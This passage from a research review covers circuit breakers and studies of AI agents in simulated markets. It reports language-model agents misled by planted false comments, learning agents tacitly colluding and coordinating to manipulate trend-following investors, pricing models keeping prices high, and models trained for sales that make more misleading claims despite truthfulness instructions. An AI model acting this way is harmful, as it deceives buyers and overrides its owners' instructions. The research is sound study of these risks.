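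*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* addresses this problem by comparing changes between groups over the same period. It finds that volatility and spreads rose immediately after the market reopened, but trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. The World Federation of Exchanges found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative, and a summary of the same research in John Lothian News adds that trading became cheaper. The two studies' findings on costs differ, perhaps because spreads were wide in the first minutes after the reopening and narrowed later.

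Pausing trading in single shares has had similarly mixed effects. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, studied the pauses that US exchanges introduced after the 2010 crash. The pauses interrupted price trends and helped prices adjust to new information, but volatility and spreads increased afterwards. A pause may therefore help buyers and sellers find a better price without calming them.

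Pauses are therefore most useful when a price is plainly wrong, as Accenture's was in 2010. Chen told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as it approached the threshold in March 2020, and that it would probably have been fine without the halts. Investors were reacting to a pandemic, and the lower prices may have been reasonable.

### Better triggers and better reopenings

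A threshold based only on the size of a fall halts the market whether the cause is a pandemic or a breakdown in trading. Chen would like regulators to look for direct evidence of disorder, and to set wider limits where prices normally move more, as in China. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a halt that depends on volatility instead of the price level, which reduces the magnet effect in its model. But investors would find it harder to know how close a halt was, and several members of the group that reviewed the March halts came to value the certainty of the present rule.

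Whether a rule limits the price or stops trading may matter less than how much price movement it allows and over what period. Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, simulated a market in which many mistaken orders pushed down the price of one share. A price limit and a trading halt had basically the same effect when both allowed the same movement over the same period. The price limit was less effective if that period was shorter than the time traders left their orders in the book. The result applies only to mistaken orders in a single share, so it has little bearing on market-wide halts.

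The evidence on how to reopen trading is more practical. In March 2020, NYSE Arca and Cboe's main exchange could extend a failed reopening auction and widen its price limits, while Nasdaq could not yet do so. Exchange-traded funds that reopened without this procedure were more likely to be paused again within half an hour. Other differences between funds on different exchanges may have contributed to this result, but it fits what happened in 2015, and Nasdaq has since adopted the procedure.

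### Linked markets and trading at night

A halt also depends on what is happening in related markets. On 9, 12 and 16 March 2020, E-mini futures fell 5% overnight, the most CME then allowed. Futures prices could therefore not show whether traders expected shares to open 5% or 10% lower, which would have indicated whether a halt was coming.

In October 2020 CME widened this overnight limit to 7%, the same as the threshold for shares, and added a second limit of 3.5% on sudden movements. It also began reopening stock-index futures ten minutes into a 15-minute halt. Share traders now have five minutes to watch futures prices before their own market reopens, which should help them judge what prices to offer. But futures would be a poor guide if few people were willing to trade them while shares were closed.

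US shares have less protection at night. The price bands apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 4:00 p.m., and the market-wide halts depend on an index that the system starts monitoring at 9:30. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the large trading firm Optiver, calls for coordinated halts in shares and futures before the opening as well. If more share trading moves into the night, both mechanisms will cover less of the market. Extending the daytime thresholds to those hours might cause needless pauses, because there are usually fewer offers in the book at night and a few orders can move a price a long way.

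### Whose control a halt restores

During a halt, a trading firm's staff can think and check its programs without losing business to rivals. A firm that stops its programs alone loses trades to the firms that carry on, which is also why North and South dropped their human checks. Most US exchanges kept accepting new orders and cancellations during the March halts, so staff could use the time to correct their instructions. Fifteen minutes would have been just enough for Citigroup's trader to cancel the mistaken sale, but not enough for Knight to stop its faulty program.

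Halts give firms this time but take away another part of their control. A pension fund that needs cash cannot sell during a halt, however carefully its managers have considered the decision, so a halt triggered by a false alarm harms the fund. In China, some investors may have sold early because they expected a halt to stop them from selling later.

Circuit breakers give the exchanges and regulators who set the rules collective control over when people trade, but not over the price. On 16 March 2020 the index fell another five percentage points after the halt, because investors still wanted to sell. This control also does not extend automatically to every market. CME was not connected to the data feed that announced the halts in shares, so its staff learned of them on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand. This took about a minute on each of the four days, and traders exchanged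 about 4,400 contracts in total during those delays.

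## AI trading agents in simulated markets

The programs in the crashes and races so far mostly followed fixed rules written by people. Newer agents can learn a strategy from experience, or read the news and decide what it means for a share price. There is little data yet on how such agents trade with one another in real markets, so researchers study them in simulated markets, where the researchers know what each asset is worth and can repeat the same trading day with different agents.

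The research covers two kinds of agent. A language-model agent reads a description of the market and responds with an order, usually with reasons. A Q-learning agent starts with no knowledge. It estimates what each action earns in each situation and updates that estimate after every result, so it comes to favour actions that have earned more.

### Do more capable models trade alike?

Mistakes by many traders do little harm if they are independent, because one trader's mistaken purchase offsets another's mistaken sale. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether this works for language models. They split each agent's order into a part that responds to the gap between price and true value, and a remainder. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, the gap gives every agent a reason to buy. The remainder covers everything else that affects the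 order, such as a recent trend or an analyst's opinion. If N agents have remainders with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more agents join, while the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. The variance for a single model was 0.021, of which 0.010 never averages out. Two models together would therefore have a variance of about 0.016, and a thousand would still have 0.010.

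The correlation was higher between models that did better on general tests of ability, while sharing a developer made no clear difference. If this is right, firms that buy agents from different companies get less variety than they might expect. But the seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the result is less certain than a standard statistical test suggests. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation even if they had the same leanings.

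The researchers then built a market for one asset and gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with copies of a language model. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. With accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as more copies took part. This was true of all three models tested.

In another version, every agent read eight comments each round claiming that its estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30% too high. In a market made up entirely of language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Claude Haiku 4.5 traded in the right direction only 54% of the time, and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 42%. With neutral comments, both had always traded in the right direction.

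The false comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured obedience. Because each market contained copies of just one language model, the experiment could not show whether a mixture of models would have done better. It is good evidence that shared false information can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but weaker evidence that capability is the cause.

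### Herding compared with finance professionals

Herding means ignoring one's own information to copy other people, which can be sensible. Suppose a share is equally likely to be good or bad, and each investor gets a private tip that is right 70% of the time. The first two investors buy, which suggests that both had good tips. The third has a bad tip, but two good tips and one bad one still make the share 70% likely to be good. If the price has not changed, the third should buy too, and so should everyone after that, whatever their own tips, so a hundred people may buy because of two tips. In a real market, each purchase tends to raise the price, which makes copying less attractive.

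In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated other researchers' herding experiment, replacing its 32 finance professionals with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Depending on the set-up, the models used their private information rationally in 61 to 97% of decisions, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. The models ignored that information in favour of what others' trades implied in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and even then the models traded against the crowd.

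The models trusted their own information too much and missed profits they could have made by learning from other people's trades. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models did follow others' trades when this was profitable, though they remained reluctant to join a crowd. Financial firms would probably give their agents similar guidance, so these results may be more realistic. Very few of the models' responses were rational when the researchers used red for good news and green for bad news.

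The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because agents can act alike without copying one another. Suppose 100 agents each follow a tip that is right 70% of the time and ignore everyone else's trades. If every agent has a separate tip, about 70 trade in the right direction and 30 in the wrong one. If they all read the same tip, all 100 are wrong 30% of the time, even though none of them is herding. Hansen and Lee gave the agents separate signals, while Ross and colleagues gave them the same comments. The more reassuring result should therefore apply where firms feed their agents their own research, and the more worrying one where agents read the same news. This does not settle whether agents act more alike as they become more capable, which Hansen and Lee did not test.

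In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) showed three language models a fake headline, and all three sold their entire holding. They did the same after reading the false press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 agents that decided this way, the headline caused a crash every time. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large companies' shares did not start in any of 300 runs. Even without false news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash like the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

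Two controls removed both effects: a halt that froze orders without waiting for the language model, and a loss limit that the model could not override. Both resemble the automatic limits that brokers already have to use, and an owner can install them on a single agent. But if only one of the 400 owners does so, the other 399 agents still sell. The market is safe only if most owners install the controls, which is a reason to make them compulsory.

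### Runs on funds and banks

Investors can also ruin a fund by leaving at the same time. Suppose 100 investors each hold a $1 share in a fund, and 80 of them are free to leave early. Anyone who does gets $1, but the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets to pay for it. If nobody leaves, each share will later be worth $1.30. With W early leavers, each investor who stays gets

1.30 · (100 − 1.25W)/(100 − W).

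| Investors who leave early | Each leaver gets | Each investor who stays gets |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | $1.00 | $1.30 |
| **40** | $1.00 | $1.08 |
| **60** | $1.00 | $0.81 |
| **80** | $1.00 | $0.00 |

Staying pays better if fewer than 48 people leave, and leaving pays better if more do. This creates two equilibria, one in which everybody stays and one in which everybody who can leave does.

*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compares Q-learning agents with language models in a game of this form. When the fund's prospects were clearly good or clearly bad, both kinds of agent did what theory predicts. When the prospects were less clear, the Q-learning agents settled on the same choice, but the language models differed in their predictions of what the others would do, so some left and some stayed.

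The researchers then added a risk that the fund's investment would fail completely. The language models calculated the average return and behaved as before. The Q-learning agents left much too often, because an agent that has lost money by staying tends to avoid staying again and so rarely learns that staying is profitable on average. Economists call this the hot stove effect. When each language model received its own imprecise information about the fund, the models formed similar beliefs and behaved nearly as theory predicts. The Q-learning agents again left more often than was good for the group.

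Language models did much worse in a game with more rounds. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026), 15 agents had deposits in a bank and could withdraw them at any point over twelve rounds. The bank could pay some of them from cash, but then had to sell assets at a discount, which left less for the rest. It would have survived if the depositors had stayed. Nobody told the agents to cause a bank run, but the bank failed in 77% of simulations across seven models, and in every simulation with four of those models. Agents that had lent money to a struggling borrower caused a default in 83% of simulations by demanding early repayment.

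Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which either outcome was possible, so these percentages are useful for comparing rules but do not predict how often real banks would fail. In one version of the bank game, depositors could form a coalition whose members had to leave their money in the bank and give notice before withdrawing it. This reduced the failure rate from 77% to 26%. In the lending game, an unpaid agreement organised by the borrower worked better than a coalition. Paying participants for their promises was less effective overall, partly because fewer of them committed early.

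The experiment supports the earlier argument that loyal agents could escape a bad equilibrium by bargaining. But the coalition worked only because the simulation enforced its members' promises, so agents acting for real depositors would need an enforceable contract or a similar guarantee.

### When language models create price bubbles

In a price bubble, people pay far more for an asset than its income justifies because they expect others to pay even more. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models in a market known for producing bubbles among people. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 rounds and earn more the closer they get. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per round, and the interest rate is 5%, so

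price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05.

If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60, which is what the dividends justify. If they all forecast 100, the price is about 98. A shared optimistic forecast therefore almost comes true, and an agent earns little by being the only one to forecast 60.

Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. Human participants had produced a bubble in five of six markets. Four of the 15 language models, including OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, produced one in every run, another did so in 40% of runs, and the other ten never did. Three of those ten, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, kept the price at or very near 60. The models that formed bubbles could generally extrapolate a trend but did not settle on the asset's underlying value.

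Markets that mixed different models were harder to predict. The researchers ran the same market 50 times with six models, only two of which had formed bubbles when placed with copies of themselves. About half of the runs had a bubble, some after a long calm period. Models that forecast a price of 60 among copies of themselves changed strategy when other models followed a trend.

A Gemini 3 Flash agent in a market with five trend-following agents began to predict what the others would forecast. It earned an average of 536 points per round, compared with 388 for each of the others. It also made bubbles rise and burst faster. GPT-5 Mini adapted more slowly in the same position and earned only 320 points, but it made bubbles more gradual. Gemini's owner would have good reason to be pleased with its results, but could not tell from them that it had made the market less stable.

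*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found much calmer markets. It had 20 copies of a model trade an asset worth 14 and compared the results with 19 markets of human traders. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the price was typically within about 0.7 of the correct value, while the average human price was typically about 21 away. Some of the six models produced bubbles, but these were small by human standards. When all six traded together, one market in three had a noticeable bubble.

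The rules may explain some of the difference. In Henning and colleagues' market, traders knew they would receive exactly 14 for each unit at the end, so paying much more was clearly a mistake. Saxena and colleagues rewarded agents for predicting a price that depended on everyone's forecasts. Real shares have no guaranteed final price either, although real traders earn money from trades rather than forecasts. In both studies, testing one model at a time poorly predicted how a mixed market would behave.

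### Trading less without an agreement

Agents can also coordinate in ways that benefit their owners at other people's expense. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and every thousand shares they buy raises the price they both pay by $1. If each buys 2,500 shares, the price rises to $105 and each makes $12,500. If each buys 3,500, the price rises to $107 and each makes only $10,500. If one buys 3,500 and the other buys 2,500, the first makes $14,000 and the second makes $10,000. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so one would expect both to buy 3,500.

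Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated markets in which learning agents traded on private information. The agents kept profits above the competitive level, although they had no agreement, could not communicate and did not intend to collude. Goldstein (2026) describes two ways this happens. When prices contain little random noise, each agent learns to hold back until the price suggests that another has traded too much, and then to trade aggressively as punishment. When prices are very noisy, the agents make a learning error that Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". An agent that loses money on an aggressive trade through bad luck gives up on such trades too early.

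In either case, the market becomes less liquid and prices reflect less of what the traders know. In the two-trader example, the share reaches $105 instead of $107, further from its true value of $110. The owners keep full control of their agents and don't want to change anything, but the people who trade with the agents are worse off. An owner reviewing the agent's orders would see only cautious, profitable trading, and a regulator looking for an agreement would find none.

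More recent work lets agents plan. An ordinary Q-learning agent reacts to the current situation, whereas a planning agent also considers how its trades will affect later prices. The model summarised in Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* includes investors who buy after prices have risen, and arbitrage traders with too little money to correct every wrong price. A few well-informed agents can then buy heavily together, wait for the rise to attract followers, and coordinate their selling to them. Goldstein reports that the agents learn to do this, and that their selling produces something like a crash. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes this strategy as a way to manipulate investors who follow price trends.

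The strategy works only if those investors are there to buy. Without them, or with enough well-funded traders betting on a fall, the agents would mostly push the price up by buying and back down by selling. The study therefore warns about markets with many trend followers and few informed firms, but does not estimate how common such markets are.

### Changing how agents sell

The automated investment advisers of the near future may all use the same few language models, and one obvious remedy is to spread clients across more of them. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tested this in a simulation based on 33 years of returns on 20 large US shares. The agents follow programmed rules, but Kohli set the similarity of their opinions partly from the correlation that Ross and colleagues had measured. A simple formula gives the number of independent investors whose opinions would vary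 as much as those of a very large group of agents:

1/[(1 − h) · (ρ + (1 − ρ)H)].

Here h is the part of an agent's opinion that is specific to its client, ρ is the part of the remaining variation that all language models share, and H measures how concentrated the market for models is. With h = 0.4, ρ = 0.48 and H = 0.66, the result is about 2, which means the agents of millions of clients would have roughly as much variety of opinion as two people. Spreading the clients over any number of equally popular models would raise the result to at most 3.5.

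However, using ten equally popular models hardly changed the severity of sudden market falls. An agent usually acts on an opinion by swapping one share for another, such as a retailer's for a bank's, which has little effect on the market as a whole. The large falls came from automatic risk rules. Half the agents sold shares of all kinds when volatility rose above a target, and some halved their holdings after losing 15%. These rules protect each client, but many agents applied them at the same moment.

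Kohli measured how much each change reduced the agents' contribution to the worst 1% of five-day market movements:

| Change | Effect on severe falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular language models | No measurable effect |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Give agents different risk limits and settings | −52% |
| Cap agents' trading when their combined orders are large | −35% |
| Last three changes together | −63% |

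The last three changes together had no measurable cost for clients. In a replay of the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, they deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points without these changes and by about 2.5 with them, though the second figure is very uncertain. In a replay of the slower 2008 decline, the agents sold early and did not deepen the eventual low.

Using a variety of language models helped when only one of them failed. Bad information from a provider that served 80% of agents lowered prices by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the provider served 10%. Variety made no difference when the same error reached every provider, which agrees with what Ross and colleagues argued about shared false information.

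The finding that opinions hardly matter depends partly on the simulation's design. Kohli's agents make only modest changes to a long-term investment plan, whereas the language models that Wang and Saxena tested sold everything after one headline. Agents that react more strongly to news might make shared opinions a much larger problem. The result on risk rules seems more robust, because the combined changes reduced severe falls by 59 to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions.

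A company that manages many clients' money could spread out its trades and vary their risk limits on its own, but the cap depends on what all companies' agents are doing together. Kohli proposes that each company send only the total of its clients' trades, with random noise added to protect their privacy. With ten million clients, the cap worked as well as it did with exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on many days when it was not needed.

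### What financial firms use today

In October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in finance, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that, of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set limits. Fewer firms used agents with conditional autonomy (22%) or broad autonomy (2%).

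These figures cover financial services in general, so an agent that handles customer complaints may count as much as one that trades. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England in June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms so far used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Small investors may be moving faster. According to a figure cited by Wang and Saxena, AI agents could trade in more than 150,000 accounts at the US broker Robinhood by September 2026. The number of accounts does not measure how much money the agents manage.

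The Bank of England published its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) on 26 November. According to Business Quarter, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered the use of AI agents in the most important parts of the financial system to be limited. But it warned that they could speed up movements of deposits and investments, and that this could cause trouble even if each agent did what its owner intended. Two weeks earlier, committee member Jonathan Hall had warned that trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten market liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

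The Bank is also running simulations in Project Logos, together with Germany's central bank and the innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Language-model agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and the researchers look for design features that make the agents herd. Breeden hopes the project can also test remedies, such as giving agents goals that include the public interest. A firm whose agent gave up profit for the public good would lose money to rivals whose agents did not, so this remedy would probably need a rule that applies to every firm.

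### A kill switch for the whole market

Breeden also raised the possibility of a safeguard, like a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Circuit breakers already stop everyone's trading after a large price fall, so the safeguard would be new only if it were triggered by the behaviour of AI agents or halted only their trading.

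Halting only the AI agents could make a fall in prices worse. Suppose sellers offer 1,000 shares and buyers want 700. If AI agents are trying to sell 700 shares and buy 400, halting them leaves 300 shares offered and 300 wanted, so the shortage of buyers disappears. If they are instead trying to sell 500 and buy 600, halting them leaves 500 shares offered and only 100 wanted. The shortage then grows from 300 shares to 400, much as it grew in 2010 when market makers' programs stopped. Before halting the agents, an authority would need to know whether they were, on balance, buying or selling.

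It would also need to know which orders came from AI agents. Business Quarter notes that financial firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it acted for and what it had permission to do. A switch meant for faulty models might also go unused in the cases these simulations make most plausible, because the depositors that caused a bank run and the agents that sold to protect their clients were not malfunctioning.

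### How much risk do AI agents add?

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that AI agents will soon cause a crash. Very few firms give them broad autonomy, and a language model that takes seconds to answer cannot compete with trading systems that act in microseconds. AI agents are more likely to replace ordinary investors than to replace the fastest trading firms. They might even trade better than those investors, since they used their private information well in the herding experiment and tracked an asset's value closely when their information was accurate.

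Kohli's simulated agents trade over days, but slow traders can still start a fast crash. The flash crash of 2010 came just after a mutual fund's sale that took about twenty minutes.

Another argument is that the danger is older than AI. Kohli points out that before the crash of October 1987, investors had $60 billion to $90 billion in funds that followed a formula for selling as prices fell. The agents in Kohli's model use similar rules, and none of them needs a language model. This is a strong argument against treating AI as a completely new cause of crashes, and it suggests that old remedies such as order limits and slower selling will remain useful. But AI could still make the risk larger by putting the same rules into millions of small accounts. Language models can also be misled by a false press release, which would not directly affect a formula that reacts only to prices.

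The most serious doubt concerns the simulations, which contain few or no experienced traders who would buy when agents sold in a panic. Such traders could make a large profit by doing so. Kohli accepts that these traders might soften a fall, but notes that they might also sell first if they could see it coming. Which they would do depends on how much money they have and how predictable the agents are. Finding out requires records of real trades by AI agents, which do not yet exist on a large scale.

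## Agents that set prices and compete for customers

Outside finance, programs already set the prices of petrol, flats and hotel rooms, and language models have begun to write advertisements and shop on people's behalf. Buyers can suffer if these agents compete too little, because prices stay high, or if they compete so hard that they become dishonest.

### Pricing software at German fuel stations

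Since 2013, every German fuel station has had to report each price change immediately to a public authority, which shares the prices with websites and apps. This helps drivers find cheap petrol, but it also shows every station what its rivals charge. In 2017, software that learns from past sales and changes prices automatically became widely available to stations.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, measured how this software affected stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices. No public record showed which stations used the software, so they inferred it from the stations' behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in an article with the same title. The team measured how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly its price reacted to crude oil prices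 and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week with the most abrupt change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Well-run stations might both earn more and adopt software sooner, which would make the software look more profitable than it is. The researchers therefore based their estimate on how many of a brand's stations had adopted, because a head office that supports the software makes adoption cheaper for all its stations, whatever their local conditions. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average.

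Stations without a local rival did not gain. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40%. In the 2021 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues, which used a slightly different test for adoption, margins in two-station markets did not change if one station adopted and rose by about 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre, if both did. A 2024 announcement of a talk by Ershov at the Marketing Science Institute gives 30% for markets with two or three stations, so the size of the rise is less certain than the finding that it occurred only when every station adopted.

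Better demand prediction alone can't easily explain the pattern, because it should also benefit stations without rivals. According to the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, perhaps because it needed time to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

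However, some of the stations counted as adopters may have changed their pricing for other reasons. It is also unclear whether rival stations used the same supplier. A shared supplier could use data from both stations to coordinate their prices. That would call for a different remedy than if two separate programs had each learned not to undercut the other.

### Language models that avoid price wars

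*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) shows that language models can keep prices high without the long training in a market that older pricing programs need. In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 each set the price of one firm's product for 300 rounds. After every round, each agent was given both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for its next turn. The agents could not communicate with each other, and neither was told that its competitor was a program.

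The experiment's formula for demand shows what was at stake. If the product costs $1 to make, two of the possible prices give these profits per round:

| | Seller 2 charges $1.92 | Seller 2 charges $1.66 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 charges $1.92** | $34 each | $20 for 1, $41 for 2 |
| **Seller 1 charges $1.66** | $41 for 1, $20 for 2 | $29 each |

A monopolist who owned both firms would charge $1.92. If the firms competed only once, each would have a reason to undercut the other until both charged $1.47, the Nash equilibrium price, and earned $22 each.

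Over repeated rounds, however, a price cut can reduce a seller's total earnings. If seller 1 cuts its price from $1.92 to $1.66, it earns an extra $7 in the first round. If seller 2 then punishes the cut by matching it for two rounds, seller 1 earns $5 less in each of those rounds than it did before the cut, so the cut has cost it $3 overall. If seller 1 then restores its price and seller 2 rewards it by doing the same, both earn $34 again. The faster a rival responds, the less a price cut earns, which may be why quick matching at fuel stations coincided with higher margins.

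Fish and colleagues tested two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned collusion or retaliation. One warned the agent not to undermine profitability, while the other noted that charging less than the competitor typically leads to more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. The average price was $1.69 with the note about lower prices and higher with the warning, where total profits also came close to a monopolist's. When the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the warning, the average price was $1.79.

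Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. The researchers tested whether such concerns affected prices by returning to earlier points in the runs and replacing an agent's notes. A warning about price wars raised the agent's next price by about four cents, and advice to undercut lowered it by about the same amount. The agents' stated reasons therefore affected their prices, although four cents is a small part of the gap between $1.47 and $1.92.

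The punishments were also mild. With the warning about profitability, an agent's next price moved on average by about a tenth of any change in its rival's price. At that rate, a permanent cut from $1.92 to $1.66 would eventually lower the rival's price by only about five cents. The seller that made the cut would earn about $39 a round, up from $34. The agents may have punished large cuts more severely than this average suggests, or they may have feared a price war that would not have happened. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) also finds that prices can approach the monopoly level even when sellers' strategies contain no explicit threats.

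### Have the sellers lost control?

The sellers have lost little they would want back, since each can still instruct or stop its agent and together they earn more than under ordinary competition. In this respect they resemble the owners of trading agents that learn to trade less aggressively. Buyers pay higher prices as a result, but they have not lost control, since they never controlled the sellers' agents.

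Still, the sellers may not have chosen the high prices. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who wants to compete fairly and asks GPT-4 whether it would lead him to collude. GPT-4 firmly answered no. Several such merchants could act in good faith and end up with high prices anyway.

Instructions can also have unexpected effects. When Fish and colleagues told the agents to prefer earlier profit, the average price hardly changed, and the agents mentioned price wars more often. The instruction should have made price cuts more attractive, because the gain from a cut comes before the punishment.

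A single seller could still have brought prices down, and profited, by making its own agent more aggressive. When one agent had the warning about profitability and the other had the reminder about lower prices, the agent with the reminder charged less and earned more, though both prices stayed above the competitive level. High prices between language models may therefore be less stable than they look, at least if sellers experiment with their instructions. By contrast, neither North nor South could gain by holding back alone, because it would only have lost slots.

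Sellers' incentive to undercut one another and laws against price-fixing agreements normally protect buyers from high prices. Agents that avoid undercutting one another without agreeing to do so weaken both protections. Each seller still controls its own agent, but a public authority loses some of its collective control over the market.

### Training a model to win customers

Competition for customers can also make agents less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. For the sales task, a model read the description of a real electronics product and wrote two pitches. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 customers, who each chose a pitch and explained why. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the winning pitch and, in one version, also to predict the customers' explanations. They did the same with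 campaign statements about real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

After training, each model competed against its original version for the same audience, so winning 50% of the contests would mean no improvement. GPT-4o also checked every message against its source for false or misleading claims. These are the results of the training that included customers' comments:

| Task and model | Contests won | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
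|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. For example, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone, and one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

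The relative increases make the changes look larger than the absolute rates in the table do. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189%, but from a rate below 2%. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the sales figure comes from training without comments and the deception figure from training with them.

The gain in sales seems to carry over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons. The cause of the deception is less certain. Larger gains mostly came with larger increases in harmful messages, which suggests that the audience's choices caused the deception. But extra training on a model's own writing might make it less accurate whatever the audience prefers. Training a model on randomly chosen pitches would help separate the two explanations.

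Competition for customers changes the agents themselves, so it weakens control over each agent as well as control in aggregate. In the race for speed, each program remained as obedient as before. Here, a firm still instructs its agent to be truthful, but the trained agent breaks that instruction more often, and the firm may not notice because sales are up.

A firm that refuses to train its model may lose customers. Suppose two shops share 1,000 customers equally. If only one trains its model and wins 56% of them, it has 560 and the other has 440. Once both train their models, each has 500 again, but customers see more false claims from both.

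But the shops may be able to solve their problem more easily than North and South could. After training, Llama won about six more sales contests in every hundred, while misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 in every hundred. Most of the gain therefore cannot have come from the pitches that GPT-4o flagged as misleading. A shop that checked for misleading pitches and discarded them would probably keep nearly all its new customers. This check is an ordinary control on a single agent, although it would miss vague exaggerations that are not clearly false.

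### Agents that buy from other agents

Customers may also use their own agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. One version had 100 customers and 300 restaurants, all represented by language models. Each customer wanted certain dishes and features, such as live music or parking. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, questioned their agents, received offers and paid for one. The customer valued a meal at twice its average price if it met every requirement, and at nothing otherwise.

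When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary search, the leading companies' models still did better than a rule of choosing the cheapest restaurant that served the right dishes.

When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small share of the restaurants they found. All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better one.

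Restaurants in such a market would have a reason to invest in faster replies instead of better food or lower prices, much as trading firms invest in faster lines. But the reward for speed comes from the customers' own agents, not the market's rules, so a customer can avoid the problem by having their agent wait for several offers, even if nobody else does. A marketplace could protect everyone by collecting offers for a minute and showing them together. Newer models may also be better at comparing offers than these models from 2024 and 2025.

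Sellers might learn to exploit whatever weaknesses remain. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit shopping agents' biases. Customers lost out even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, cite early evidence that more capable agents tend to negotiate better deals for their users. They expect agents to negotiate ever faster, as trading programs do, which could widen the gap between people with good agents and people with poor ones.

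### What competition law can reach

In the United States, cases about pricing software rest on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. PYMNTS's *Between Efficiency and Illegality* points out that high prices alone do not prove a violation, because lawful behaviour can also cause them. In the first criminal case, in 2015, pricing algorithms carried out a human plan, and David Topkins pleaded guilty to using them to coordinate the prices of posters sold online.

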